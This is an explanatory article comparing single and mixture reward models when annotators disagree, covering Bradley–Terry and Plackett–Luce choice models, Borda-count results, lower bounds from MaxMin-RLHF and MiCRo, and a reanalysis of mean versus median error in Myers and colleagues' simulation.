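# Single and mixture reward models for people with different preferences

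## What do a single reward model and a mixture assume about people?

A reward model is a function that gives each possible outcome a numerical score for how good it is. Researchers fit it to people's choices, then train a robot or a language model to produce outcomes that score well. A single reward model uses one function for everybody, while a mixture reward model uses several, each with a weight, and suits data from people who want different things.

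Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off it. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys. One user may rank the bottom shelf first because nothing will fall, while another would risk knocking fruit off the middle shelf to keep the banana with the other fruit. If the designers fit one reward function to both users' rankings, they are fitting it to contradictory answers, and Myers and colleagues expect the robot to fail at the task as a result.

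Most people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to state a rule for scoring them, so designers usually collect comparisons or rankings of outcomes from people, called annotators, rather than write the scores by hand. The best-known use of this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

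### From scores to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so a reward model needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities of choosing. For pairs the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If options A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

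$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a user's rewards are 2 for the bottom shelf, 1 for the top and 0 for the middle. The user then prefers bottom to top with probability 0.73 and bottom to middle with probability 0.88. Adding 10 to all three rewards changes neither probability, because only differences enter the formula. Doubling the rewards raises the probability of preferring bottom to top from 0.73 to 0.88. The size of a difference therefore measures how reliably the user chooses the better option.

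The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The person picks a favorite from the whole set, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks again from what is left, and so on down:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{a_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_{a_j}}}.$$

For the same user, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The bottom shelf comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The top shelf then beats the middle one with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The ranking bottom, top, middle therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

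Both formulas assume that the options have one underlying order and that departures from it are noise. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Plackett–Luce also assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. In any single Plackett–Luce model with distinct rewards, the reverse of the most likely ranking is the least likely. For the user above, the ranking middle, top, bottom has a probability of 0.02.

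If a second user gives exactly that ranking again and again, a single model can treat the answers as a long run of accidents, or it can move the three rewards closer together, which makes everyone look less decisive than they are. It cannot represent two people who are each quite sure and want opposite things. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) cites studies of preference datasets which found that much of the disagreement between people is systematic rather than careless, so this limitation matters in practice.

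### Several reward functions at once

A mixture gives each point of view its own reward function. Each of these functions is a component, and its mixing weight $\alpha_m$ is the share of answers that come from it. With $M$ components, the probability of an answer $x$ (a comparison or a ranking) is the weighted sum

$$P(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \, P_m(x), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m = 1,$$

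where $P_m$ is the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce probability under component $m$'s rewards. One can picture each answer arising in two steps: chance picks a component according to the weights, and then the component's rewards govern the choice. A single reward model is the case $M=1$.

A mixture might give a weight of 0.6 to a bottom-shelf component with the rewards used so far, and 0.4 to a middle-shelf component with those rewards reversed (middle 2, top 1, bottom 0). The ranking bottom, top, middle then has probability 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.30, and its reverse has probability 0.21. The other four rankings each have a probability between 0.10 and 0.14. The two most likely rankings are therefore opposites, which no single Plackett–Luce model can produce.

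The formula averages the two components' probabilities, not their rewards, and the results differ. Averaging the rewards would put the bottom shelf 0.4 ahead of the middle one, which gives a 0.60 chance of preferring the bottom shelf; the mixture gives 0.58. The gap is small here, but a mixture also need not obey Luce's axiom, even though each component does. In the example, the odds of choosing bottom over top are 1.2 to 1 when only those two shelves are available. When the middle shelf is added, bottom comes first 1.8 times as often as top, because most of the middle shelf's first choices come from the middle-shelf component, which would otherwise have favored the top.

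Mixtures are awkward because nobody records which component an answer came from. In Myers and colleagues' setup, the algorithm shows a user a set of robot movements and gets back a ranking with no record of who gave it. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures of Plackett–Luce models to rankings of language-model responses, and likewise attaches a hidden group label to every ranking.

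Designers could label the banana data by sorting rankings according to the preferred shelf, but it is much less clear what should count as aggressive or timid in driving data. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids that problem but leaves very little data per model. Myers and colleagues also object that one person can supply several modes. For example, a driver who is usually timid may drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

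One of their user studies created this situation with a simulated moon lander. At each query, a participant saw an instruction either to land softly on the pad (probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (probability 0.4). The learning algorithm did not receive the instruction. The two components in those data represent two tasks, and the same people supplied the answers for both. The formula therefore does not require a component to represent a group of people, although a component is usually read as the preferences of one group.

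A mixture model also assumes either that the hidden label belongs to the answer or that it belongs to the person. Myers and colleagues draw a new component for every answer. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, place each person in one class, which all of that person's answers share. In the shelf example, suppose one user first gives the ranking bottom, top, middle and then its exact reverse. The probability of that pair of answers is 0.063 with a new draw each time, but 0.012 with one fixed component per person, because the user would then have to contradict a settled preference. A fixed label suits stable tastes and uses the information about who gave each answer, but it fits the hurried driver badly.

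Some models fall in between. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, also models how a person moves between modes. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow car may lose patience and start to care more about speed than about keeping a distance. For language models, *MiCRo* (2025) lets the mixing weights depend on the prompt, so the balance of opinion can differ between kinds of question.

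### What "multimodal" means

Papers on this subject often call a single reward model unimodal and a mixture multimodal. A mode is a peak in a distribution, but papers differ in which distribution they describe. Myers and colleagues describe a distribution over reward functions, where the data come from several functions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the distribution of scores for one response. Its model draws many scores for the same answer to the same prompt, and these may cluster around a low value and a high one when annotators are split. A footnote in the paper distinguishes this from the more common use of "multimodal" for systems that handle text, images and audio.

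The two statistical senses overlap but are not the same. Suppose half the annotators like a long answer and dislike a short one, and the other half have the opposite preferences. The scores for each answer then have two peaks, but looking at each answer's scores separately does not show that the people who like the long answer are the ones who dislike the short one. A mixture does represent this link, because each component scores both answers.

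Bıyık also distinguishes a multimodal reward from a merely nonlinear one. Suppose a driver turning left across traffic suddenly sees an oncoming car that a truck had hidden. Speeding through the turn or braking hard avoids a crash, but something in between may cause one. A single nonlinear reward function can have two peaks, scoring both maneuvers high and the middle course low. But it still has to rank one maneuver above the other, for everyone and every time, whereas a mixture can include both rankings.

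### Features, weights and maximum likelihood

So far each shelf has had a reward of its own, which is no help with an outcome that nobody has ranked. The usual remedy is to describe every outcome by a list of numbers, its features, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

$$r_m(\xi) = w_m^{\top} \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of features of outcome $\xi$ and $w_m$ holds component $m$'s weights. (These reward weights say how much each feature counts. The mixing weights say how common each component is.) Consider just two features, "nothing fell" and "on the middle shelf", each worth 1 if true and 0 if not. A user with weights of 2 and 1 gives 2 points to a safe placement on the bottom shelf and 1 point to a middle-shelf placement that knocks an apple down. A user with weights of 2 and 3 gives them 2 and 3 points, and so prefers the fallen apple.

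For the real robot, Myers and colleagues described each of 351 recorded movements with 13 features. The features cover the target shelf, the speed, where the robot gripped the banana, where on the shelf it placed the banana, and whether anything fell. Some features are products such as speed × (1 − speed), which is largest at a moderate speed, so even a linear reward can favor moderate speeds.

In a language model, the features come from the network. Lambert describes the common design as a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single score. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes one known set of features for everyone and a separate vector of weights for each type of person. This lets people differ in how much they care about each feature, but if some of them care about something that no feature captures,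 no choice of weights will represent their preferences.

Researchers mostly find the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. If annotators preferred the bottom shelf to the top one in 7 comparisons out of 10, and $p$ is the model's probability of that preference, the data have probability $p^7(1-p)^3$. This is 0.0010 at $p=0.5$, 0.0022 at $p=0.7$ and 0.0005 at $p=0.9$. It is highest at $p=0.7$, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(7/3), or 0.85. In practice, researchers maximize the logarithm, which turns the product over answers into a sum. For a single Bradley–Terry model, each comparison's term in the sum is the logarithm of the logistic function applied to the chosen option's reward minus the rejected one's. With linear rewards, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two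 options' features.

For a mixture, the quantity to maximize over $n$ answers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \left( \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \, P_m(x_i) \right).$$

The inner sum is there because the labels are missing. If they were known, one could sort the answers by label and fit each component separately. Fitting without them requires iterative algorithms that estimate the labels and rewards together.

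### The same idea in economics

Economists were fitting such models long before reward models were used to train chatbots. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) credits two papers from 1980 with introducing the mixed logit model, in which the weights of a choice model vary across the population. The weights may vary continuously. If they can take only a finite number of values, economists call the model a latent class model, which has the same form as a mixture reward model.

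Greene and Hensher interviewed 274 car drivers in New Zealand, each of whom made 16 choices among types of road that differed in travel time, cost and the share of time spent with another vehicle close behind. Dividing the weight on tailgating by the weight on cost gives the amount a driver would pay to cut the share of time spent being tailgated by one percentage point. In the single model, this is about 8 cents. The latent class model is a mixture of three classes, with mixing weights of 0.32, 0.27 and 0.41, and the amounts are about 6 cents, 42 cents and 2 cents respectively.

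## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

In Greene and Hensher's road study, the single model's estimate of the value of one percentage point less tailgating was about 8 cents. The estimates for the three classes of drivers, weighted by class share, average about 14 cents, so the single model did not recover the drivers' average value. Maximum likelihood averages people's choices, and the result can differ a lot from their average reward.

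### Averaging choices

When many people compare the same two options, maximum likelihood sets the first option's probability of winning to $\bar p$, the share of answers that favor it, as it did for the two shelves. It doesn't matter who gave which answer. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write this for a population made up of groups as $\bar p = \sum_u \alpha_u p_u$, where $p_u$ is the probability that someone in group $u$ prefers the first option and $\alpha_u$ is the group's share of the answers. An annotator who answers ten times as many questions as another therefore counts ten times as much.

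A single model can always match this average when there are two options, but it may not be able to when there are three. Suppose two groups each supply half the answers. Group 1 gives options A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and group 2 gives them rewards of 0, 2 and 0. The table shows how often each group prefers one option to another under the Bradley–Terry model, the population's average, and a single model's closest fit to that average.

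| Preference | Group 1 | Group 2 | Population | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| A over C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The population has even odds between A and B and odds of 7.4 to 1 for B over C, so a single model that fits both must put the odds of A over C at 7.4 to 1. That is a probability of 0.88, but the true probability is 0.74. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

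If annotators compare each pair equally often, maximum likelihood gives rewards of 1.57 for B, 1.35 for A and 0 for C. These rewards miss each of the three probabilities by 0.05, and collecting more answers does not reduce the error. They match nobody in the population, since group 1 puts A ahead of B by 2 and group 2 puts B ahead of A by 2. They also differ from the average rewards, which are 2 for both A and B and 0 for C. The groups agree only on the comparison between B and C. Both put B ahead by exactly 2, but their disagreement about A reduces the fitted difference to 1.57.

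Averaging choices differs from averaging rewards because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone whose reward for one option is 4 points higher than for another picks it 98% of the time, and a lead of 40 points can add only the last 2%. Shirali and colleagues approximate the effect with a Taylor expansion. If $\Delta_u$ is group $u$'s difference in reward between two options and $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, then

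$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $\bar\Delta$ is positive, so disagreement makes the population look less decisive than its average member. When the groups differ only slightly, the variance is small, and a single model comes close to the average reward after all.

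### The Borda count

The single model in the example puts B ahead of A, although the population is split evenly between them. The reason lies in the condition that holds at the maximum of the likelihood. For every option $a$,

$$\sum_{c\neq a} \sigma(r_a-r_c) = \sum_{c\neq a} \bar p(a,c),$$

where $\bar p(a,c)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $a$ if it meets each other option once, and the right side is the number that it actually gets. B gets 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38 wins, A gets 1.24 and C gets 0.38. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the rewards have to follow the order of the totals. B does better than A because it does better against C.

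The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, whatever causes the disagreement. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. It still holds if the designer penalizes large scores. A real reward model computes its scores from features or a network that all options share, so the theorem is only a guide to how it will rank them.

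Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count and the average reward disagree. Call the options X, Y and Z:

| Share of people | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Everyone in this example always picks the option with the higher reward. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating an option drawn at random, where a comparison with itself counts as one half. X has more than twice the average reward of Y, and 60% of people prefer it to both Y and Z. A single model still ranks Y first because 90% of people prefer Y to Z, which gives Y the highest Borda count. The ranking would be the same even if the 60% valued X at 1,000, because the Borda count depends only on the order of each person's rewards. The majority's 7-point gap between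 X and Y counts as one place, the same as their 1-point gap between Y and Z.

Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The minority who need the grant care strongly about it. Mentioning it has the higher average reward, but the single reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that average reward is always the better criterion, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

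They also prove that average reward and Borda count order the options the same way if people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, given a mild condition on that distribution. This assumption describes ordinary noise quite well but controversy badly, because people tend to disagree about some options much more than others. In one of their simulations, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's reward equals its number. From 0.8 upward, the reward is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average reward therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but an option at 0.9 has about the same Borda count as one at 0.4. The fitted model closely followed the Borda count.

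The Borda count also depends on which comparisons the designers collect. Shirali and colleagues study this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward implied by the trained model ranks responses by Borda count, with each opposing response weighted by how often it appears in the data. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user assign rewards of 6 and 3 to the first response, 1 and 9 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third, so the second has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks the second above the first, but at 4% it ranks the first above the second, and collecting more data doesn't remove this effect.

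To see how much the sampling of answers might matter in practice, they estimated the rewards that different groups of respondents would give to the answers in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions (20%), some unequal sampling of the answers gave a different Borda ranking than equal sampling did, and for 136 it changed the top choice. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough. Nobody trained a model on the survey data, but these estimates suggest that a sizable minority of rankings depend on how often each answer is sampled.

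Another consequence is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, a point Siththaranjan and colleagues take from the literature on voting. In the A, B, C example, group 1 wants A to come first, but B wins. If group 1's members answered as though B were worth 0 and C were worth 2, A would still get 1.24 wins, B would drop from 1.38 to 0.95, and A would come first.

The same averaging occurs when annotators follow conflicting instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on all the data, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4%, and the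 combined model for 25.1%. The combined model gave up much of the safety but kept most of the helpfulness, picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average reward

No algorithm can always recover the average reward from data that do not record who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the other option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In a second population, that same option is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations split 50:50. An algorithm therefore gets the same data in both cases and has to give the same ranking, which is wrong for one of the populations.

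Averaging the answers hides how strongly people feel even when, unlike these people, they sometimes make mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry, a stronger preference produces more consistent choices. Suppose a quarter of the population prefers the first option by 4.6 points and so chooses it 99% of the time, while the other three quarters prefer the second by 0.68 and choose it 66% of the time. The answers again split 50:50, although the first option is ahead by 0.64 on average. Swapping the two options' names changes the sign of the average but leaves the data the same.

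Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice and any number of options. One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everybody's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, and then adds indifferent people until the original ones make up only $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but almost all the answers are now coin flips. If one option leads another by 1 point on average and $\gamma$ is 100, then 1% of people favor it by 100 points and it wins 50.5% of comparisons. If $\gamma$ is 10,000, it wins 50.005%. No fixed number of comparisons guarantees a ranking better than chance for every such population.

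The populations in this proof are extreme, and the theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for all of them. Designers who know something about the groups or the annotators may do better. For example, if one member of each group answers every question, designers can keep only the unanimous answers. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that everyone picks an option is the product of each group's probability of picking it, so the odds between the two unanimous outcomes depend on the sum of the groups' rewards. With equally large groups, a model fitted to those answers recovers the average reward (up to a constant).

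Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the unanimous answers agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, while an ordinary single model trained on anonymous answers agreed on 89.6%. The theoretical gap between the two orderings appeared in this test but affected a small share of the pairs.

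### Two lower bounds on the error

Two theorems about language models try to put a floor under the harm that a single model does. Lemma 1 of *MaxMin-RLHF* concerns the distance between the weights $w^*$ of the single model and the weights $w_u$ of a particular group:

$$\lVert w^*-w_u\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\alpha_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\alpha_u$ is the group's share and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of any option's feature vector. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the distance between two groups by how far apart their choice probabilities are, and $\epsilon$ is group $u$'s distance from a chosen reference group minus the largest distance of any other group from it. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. The bound is larger for a small group with unusual preferences, though in their proof they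 call a group the minority because of its distinctiveness, not its size.

The lemma assumes that each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in features shared by all groups, that data are unlimited, and that $\epsilon$ is positive. The proof also assumes that the single model reproduces the population's average probabilities exactly, which the A, B, C example shows is not always possible. Even without that assumption, a single model cannot match groups whose weights differ, because it has only one set of weights.

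Suppose two options have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. Two equally large groups give this feature weights of 1 and −1, so they choose the first option with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The population therefore splits 50:50, and the single model learns a weight of 0. That weight is at a distance of 1 from each group's, while the lemma guarantees only 0.06, so the bound is correct but loose. More importantly, the single model predicts the population's 50:50 split perfectly. The lemma is about weights, as is the weight error that robotics papers report, and the weights can be far from everybody's even when the predictions are as good as possible.

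Theorem 3.2 of *MiCRo* is about predictions. It assumes that the answers come from $K$ Bradley–Terry groups and that each group has a probability of at least $\rho$ for every prompt. The cross-entropy loss of a model is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to each answer, so lower is better. According to the theorem, the loss of any single reward model is at least

$$2\rho K\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(s_z)\big] + H,$$

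where $x$ is the prompt, $s_z$ is group $z$'s average difference in reward between the two responses, and $H$ is an entropy term. The paper calls this an irreducible error, because no choice of reward function can avoid it.

How serious this is depends on $H$, the loss that would remain if the variance were zero. $H$ adds up the uncertainty within each group, so the comparison is with a predictor that knows which group each answer came from. For the two opposite groups, such a predictor has a loss of 0.582 per answer. A predictor that doesn't know the group can do no better than 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), because the answers split 50:50. A flat reward that scores both options equally achieves exactly this loss, and so does the true mixture. Without the group labels, therefore, no model can remove the error, including a mixture.

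The test also exposes a problem with the formula as printed. The groups' differences in reward are 1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, and $2\rho K$ is 2, so the lower bound comes to 2.58, far above the flat reward's actual loss. The theorem makes sense if the variance is instead that of the groups' choice probabilities, which gives a bound of 0.689, just below the actual loss.

The A, B, C example separates the two sources of loss, since there a single model cannot fit the population's averages:

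| Loss per answer | Two opposite groups | A, B, C example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that knows each answer's group | 0.582 | 0.374 |
| Best predictor that does not (the true mixture) | 0.693 | 0.543 |
| Best single reward model | 0.693 | 0.552 |

The single model trails the first predictor by 0.178 in this example, but a mixture given isolated anonymous comparisons can recover only 0.008 of that, or about 5%. Recovering more requires inferring which group the person belongs to, for instance from their other answers. *MiCRo*'s theorem is a good argument for finding out who is answering, but it does not establish that a mixture will predict anonymous comparisons noticeably better than a single model.

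### What happens to a minority

Averaging is most clearly harmful when one group is larger than the other. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play two groups of annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary-school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then trained single reward models on different mixes of the two groups and measured how often each model picked the response that each group preferred. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the results for the two groups, weighted by group size.

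| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total in the paper | Total weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy has occurred by the time the majority is two to one, when it falls from 0.704 to 0.488. At ten to one it is 0.42. The majority's accuracy rises by only about 5 points. All the group accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which would fit a test set of 250 comparisons per group and a standard error of about 0.03. If so, the minority's drop is much too large to be chance, but the small differences between the majority's last three figures could be. The evidence comes from one pair of artificial groups given deliberately opposite instructions, and real annotators'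 preferences may overlap more.

The paper's total is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies, so it gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. It falls from 0.686 to 0.568. A test set that mirrored the population would instead weight each group by its size, and that weighted total dips at 2:1 and then returns to 0.689, slightly above where it began. A designer who tracked only the weighted total would see almost no difference between the first model and the last, although the last model picks the response that the minority likes less 58% of the time.

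## Why is a single model's average error so sensitive to outliers, and what does the median show?

Averages can also mislead when researchers test a method on many simulated populations, because a few populations may account for most of the average error. In the simulation that Myers and colleagues use to argue for mixtures, the single model's mean error rose with more data, while its median error hardly changed.

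### The simulation

Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of experts. They drew each expert's reward weights independently from a standard normal distribution, and the first expert's share of the answers uniformly from 0 to 1. Each pair answered 15 queries. For each query, one of the two experts, chosen according to the shares, ranked six randomly selected robot trajectories under a Plackett–Luce model. The queries were random because a method that looks for informative questions might favor one of the models.

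As the rankings accumulated, the two-component mixture's error fell, while the single model's mean error rose unstably and its median stayed roughly constant. Myers and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to outliers, meaning pairs of experts whose weights are far apart, so that the single model learns neither expert's weights. They therefore plot the median and the first and third quartiles as well as the mean. They take the flat median as a sign that a single model cannot learn from mixed data. Bıyık, a coauthor, repeats the result and the explanation in a later thesis.

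### How the weight error works

The error in this simulation is the squared distance between the true and learned reward weights, summed over the $M$ experts:

$$E=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert w_m^*-\hat w_m\rVert^2.$$

Here $w_m^*$ denotes expert $m$'s true weights and $\hat w_m$ the learned ones. The components of a fitted mixture come in no particular order, so the first component may describe the second expert. Myers and colleagues therefore match components to experts with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total error. There are two possible matchings with two components and 120 with five, the number used in another of their experiments.

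Suppose there is one feature, the experts' weights are 2 and −1, and the mixture has learned −0.5 and 1.5. Matching them in that order gives an error of 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. Swapping the mixture's components reduces the error to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and this lower value is the one used.

A single model has one estimate, which Myers and colleagues compare with both experts. An estimate of 0.5 has an error of 1.5² + 1.5², or 4.5. An estimate of 2 matches the first expert exactly but has an error of 9, all from the second.

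This convention makes the comparison possible but is somewhat arbitrary. When Myers and colleagues later fitted one, three, five and seven components to data from five experts, they dropped the weight error on the grounds that it is not well defined when the number of components differs from the number of experts.

The mixing weights do not appear in the formula, so an expert who gives 1% of the answers counts as much as one who gives 99%. The measure also includes errors that don't affect any choice. In the banana task, three features indicate the target shelf, and exactly one of them equals 1 in every trajectory. Adding 5 to each of an expert's weights on these features raises every reward by 5 and leaves every ranking's probability unchanged, but adds 75 to that expert's squared error.

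### The smallest error a single model can have

For two experts, the single model's error splits into two parts:

$$\lVert w_1^*-\hat w\rVert^2+\lVert w_2^*-\hat w\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert w_1^*-w_2^*\rVert^2+2\,\Big\lVert \hat w-\tfrac{w_1^*+w_2^*}{2}\Big\rVert^2.$$

The second part is zero when the estimate lies exactly midway between the experts. The first part does not depend on the estimate, so no single model can get below it. In the one-feature example, the experts are 3 apart, so this minimum is 3²/2, or 4.5.

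The simulation's prior determines how this floor varies from pair to pair. Each expert's weight on a feature has variance 1, so the difference between two experts' weights has variance 2. Half the squared distance therefore follows a chi-squared distribution, as the sum of one squared standard normal variable per feature. Myers and colleagues do not name the task behind this simulation, but their moon lander task has eight features. With eight features, the floor has a mean of 8, a median of about 7.3 and a 95th percentile of about 15.5. With the 13 features of the banana task, those figures are 13, 12.3 and 22.4. The calculations below use eight features.

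### Does distance between the experts explain the rising mean?

Pairs that are far apart have high floors, as Myers and colleagues suggest, but the differences are modest. The mean floor exceeds the median by only 0.7, and even the most distant of 100 pairs would typically have a floor of about 21. The floor depends only on the experts, so it stays the same however many rankings the model receives. Any rise in the mean must therefore come from the second part of the error, the estimate's distance from the midpoint.

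The next table gives the mean weight error that various estimates would have under the simulation's prior. If the estimate is $k$ times the first expert's weights, the mean error is $16(k^2-k+1)$.

| The single model's estimate | Mean weight error |
|---|---|
| Midpoint between the experts | 8 |
| Average of the experts, weighted by their shares of the answers | 10.7 |
| All weights zero | 16 |
| One expert's exact weights | 16 |
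| Twice one expert's weights | 48 |
| Five times one expert's weights | 336 |

An untrained model with all its weights at zero does as well on this measure as a model that has learned one expert perfectly. Their medians are also close, at about 15.3 and 14.7. A single model could therefore start at zero weights and learn to predict the more talkative expert very well while its median error stayed almost flat. The flat median is good evidence that the model does not get closer to both experts, but it doesn't show that the model learns nothing.

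The mean can be well above 16 only if some estimates have weights that are much too large. Maximum likelihood can produce such estimates when the answers are too consistent. If the bottom shelf beats the top one in 19 of 20 comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is ln 19, or 2.94. If it wins all 20, there is no finite estimate, because a larger difference always makes the data more probable. The same happens with several features whenever some set of weights reproduces every ranking. To reproduce one ranking of six trajectories, the weights only have to make the five gaps between neighbors positive, and eight features are generally enough for that. So after the first query, the likelihood usually has no maximum at finite weights, and the size of the estimate depends on a prior or on where the fitting procedure stops.

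Contradictions between the experts would normally prevent this, but they can only arise if both experts answer. Because the shares are random, the chance that the first $n$ answers all come from one expert is $2/(n+1)$. This is one in three for five answers and one in eight for all 15, so in about 12 of the 100 pairs, one expert never answers. With equal shares, the chance for 15 answers would be one in 16,384.

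In those runs a single model is the correct model for the data it gets. If its estimate is eight times the first expert's weights, the weight error is still likely to be around 900. But a robot using that estimate would choose the same trajectory as the expert, because multiplying all the weights by eight does not change which trajectory scores best. The model would have the expert's preferences right but would be far too confident about close choices.

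This account is inferred from the set-up, because Myers and colleagues report summaries, not individual runs. Distance between experts may still play a part, because experts who are far apart tend to have larger weights, which make their rankings more consistent and so encourage overshooting. The account explains very large errors in a few runs better than a mean that keeps rising, because additional answers usually reduce an estimate that is too large.

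### One bad run and the median

Suppose 100 runs all have errors at their floors, with a mean of 8 and a median of 7.3. If the error in one run jumps to 1,000, the mean rises by about 10, to 18, and that run accounts for more than half of the total error. The median rises by about 0.1 at most, because one run can shift the middle of the ranking by only one place. If that run was already in the upper half, the median does not change.

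A single extreme run can make the mean error arbitrarily large, while it takes about half the runs to do this to the median and about a quarter to do it to the upper quartile. The median is therefore a safer basis for Myers and colleagues' main comparison. For a typical pair of experts, 15 rankings brought the mixture closer to the truth but did not bring the single model closer. This conclusion doesn't depend on a few extreme runs, as a comparison of the means might.

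The median doesn't show how large a method's errors are in the populations it serves worst. If method A has an error of 8 in all 100 populations, while method B has an error of 7 in 60 of them and 1,000 in the other 40, B has the lower median. The upper quartile would reveal B's failures here, but not if B failed in only 20 populations. Those failures might be the most important fact about the method, particularly if the populations where they occur have something in common, such as a small and distinctive minority.

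Showing every run is safer. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) plot the results of all ten of their runs from worst to best, so readers can see whether a method improves the typical run, the worst runs or both.

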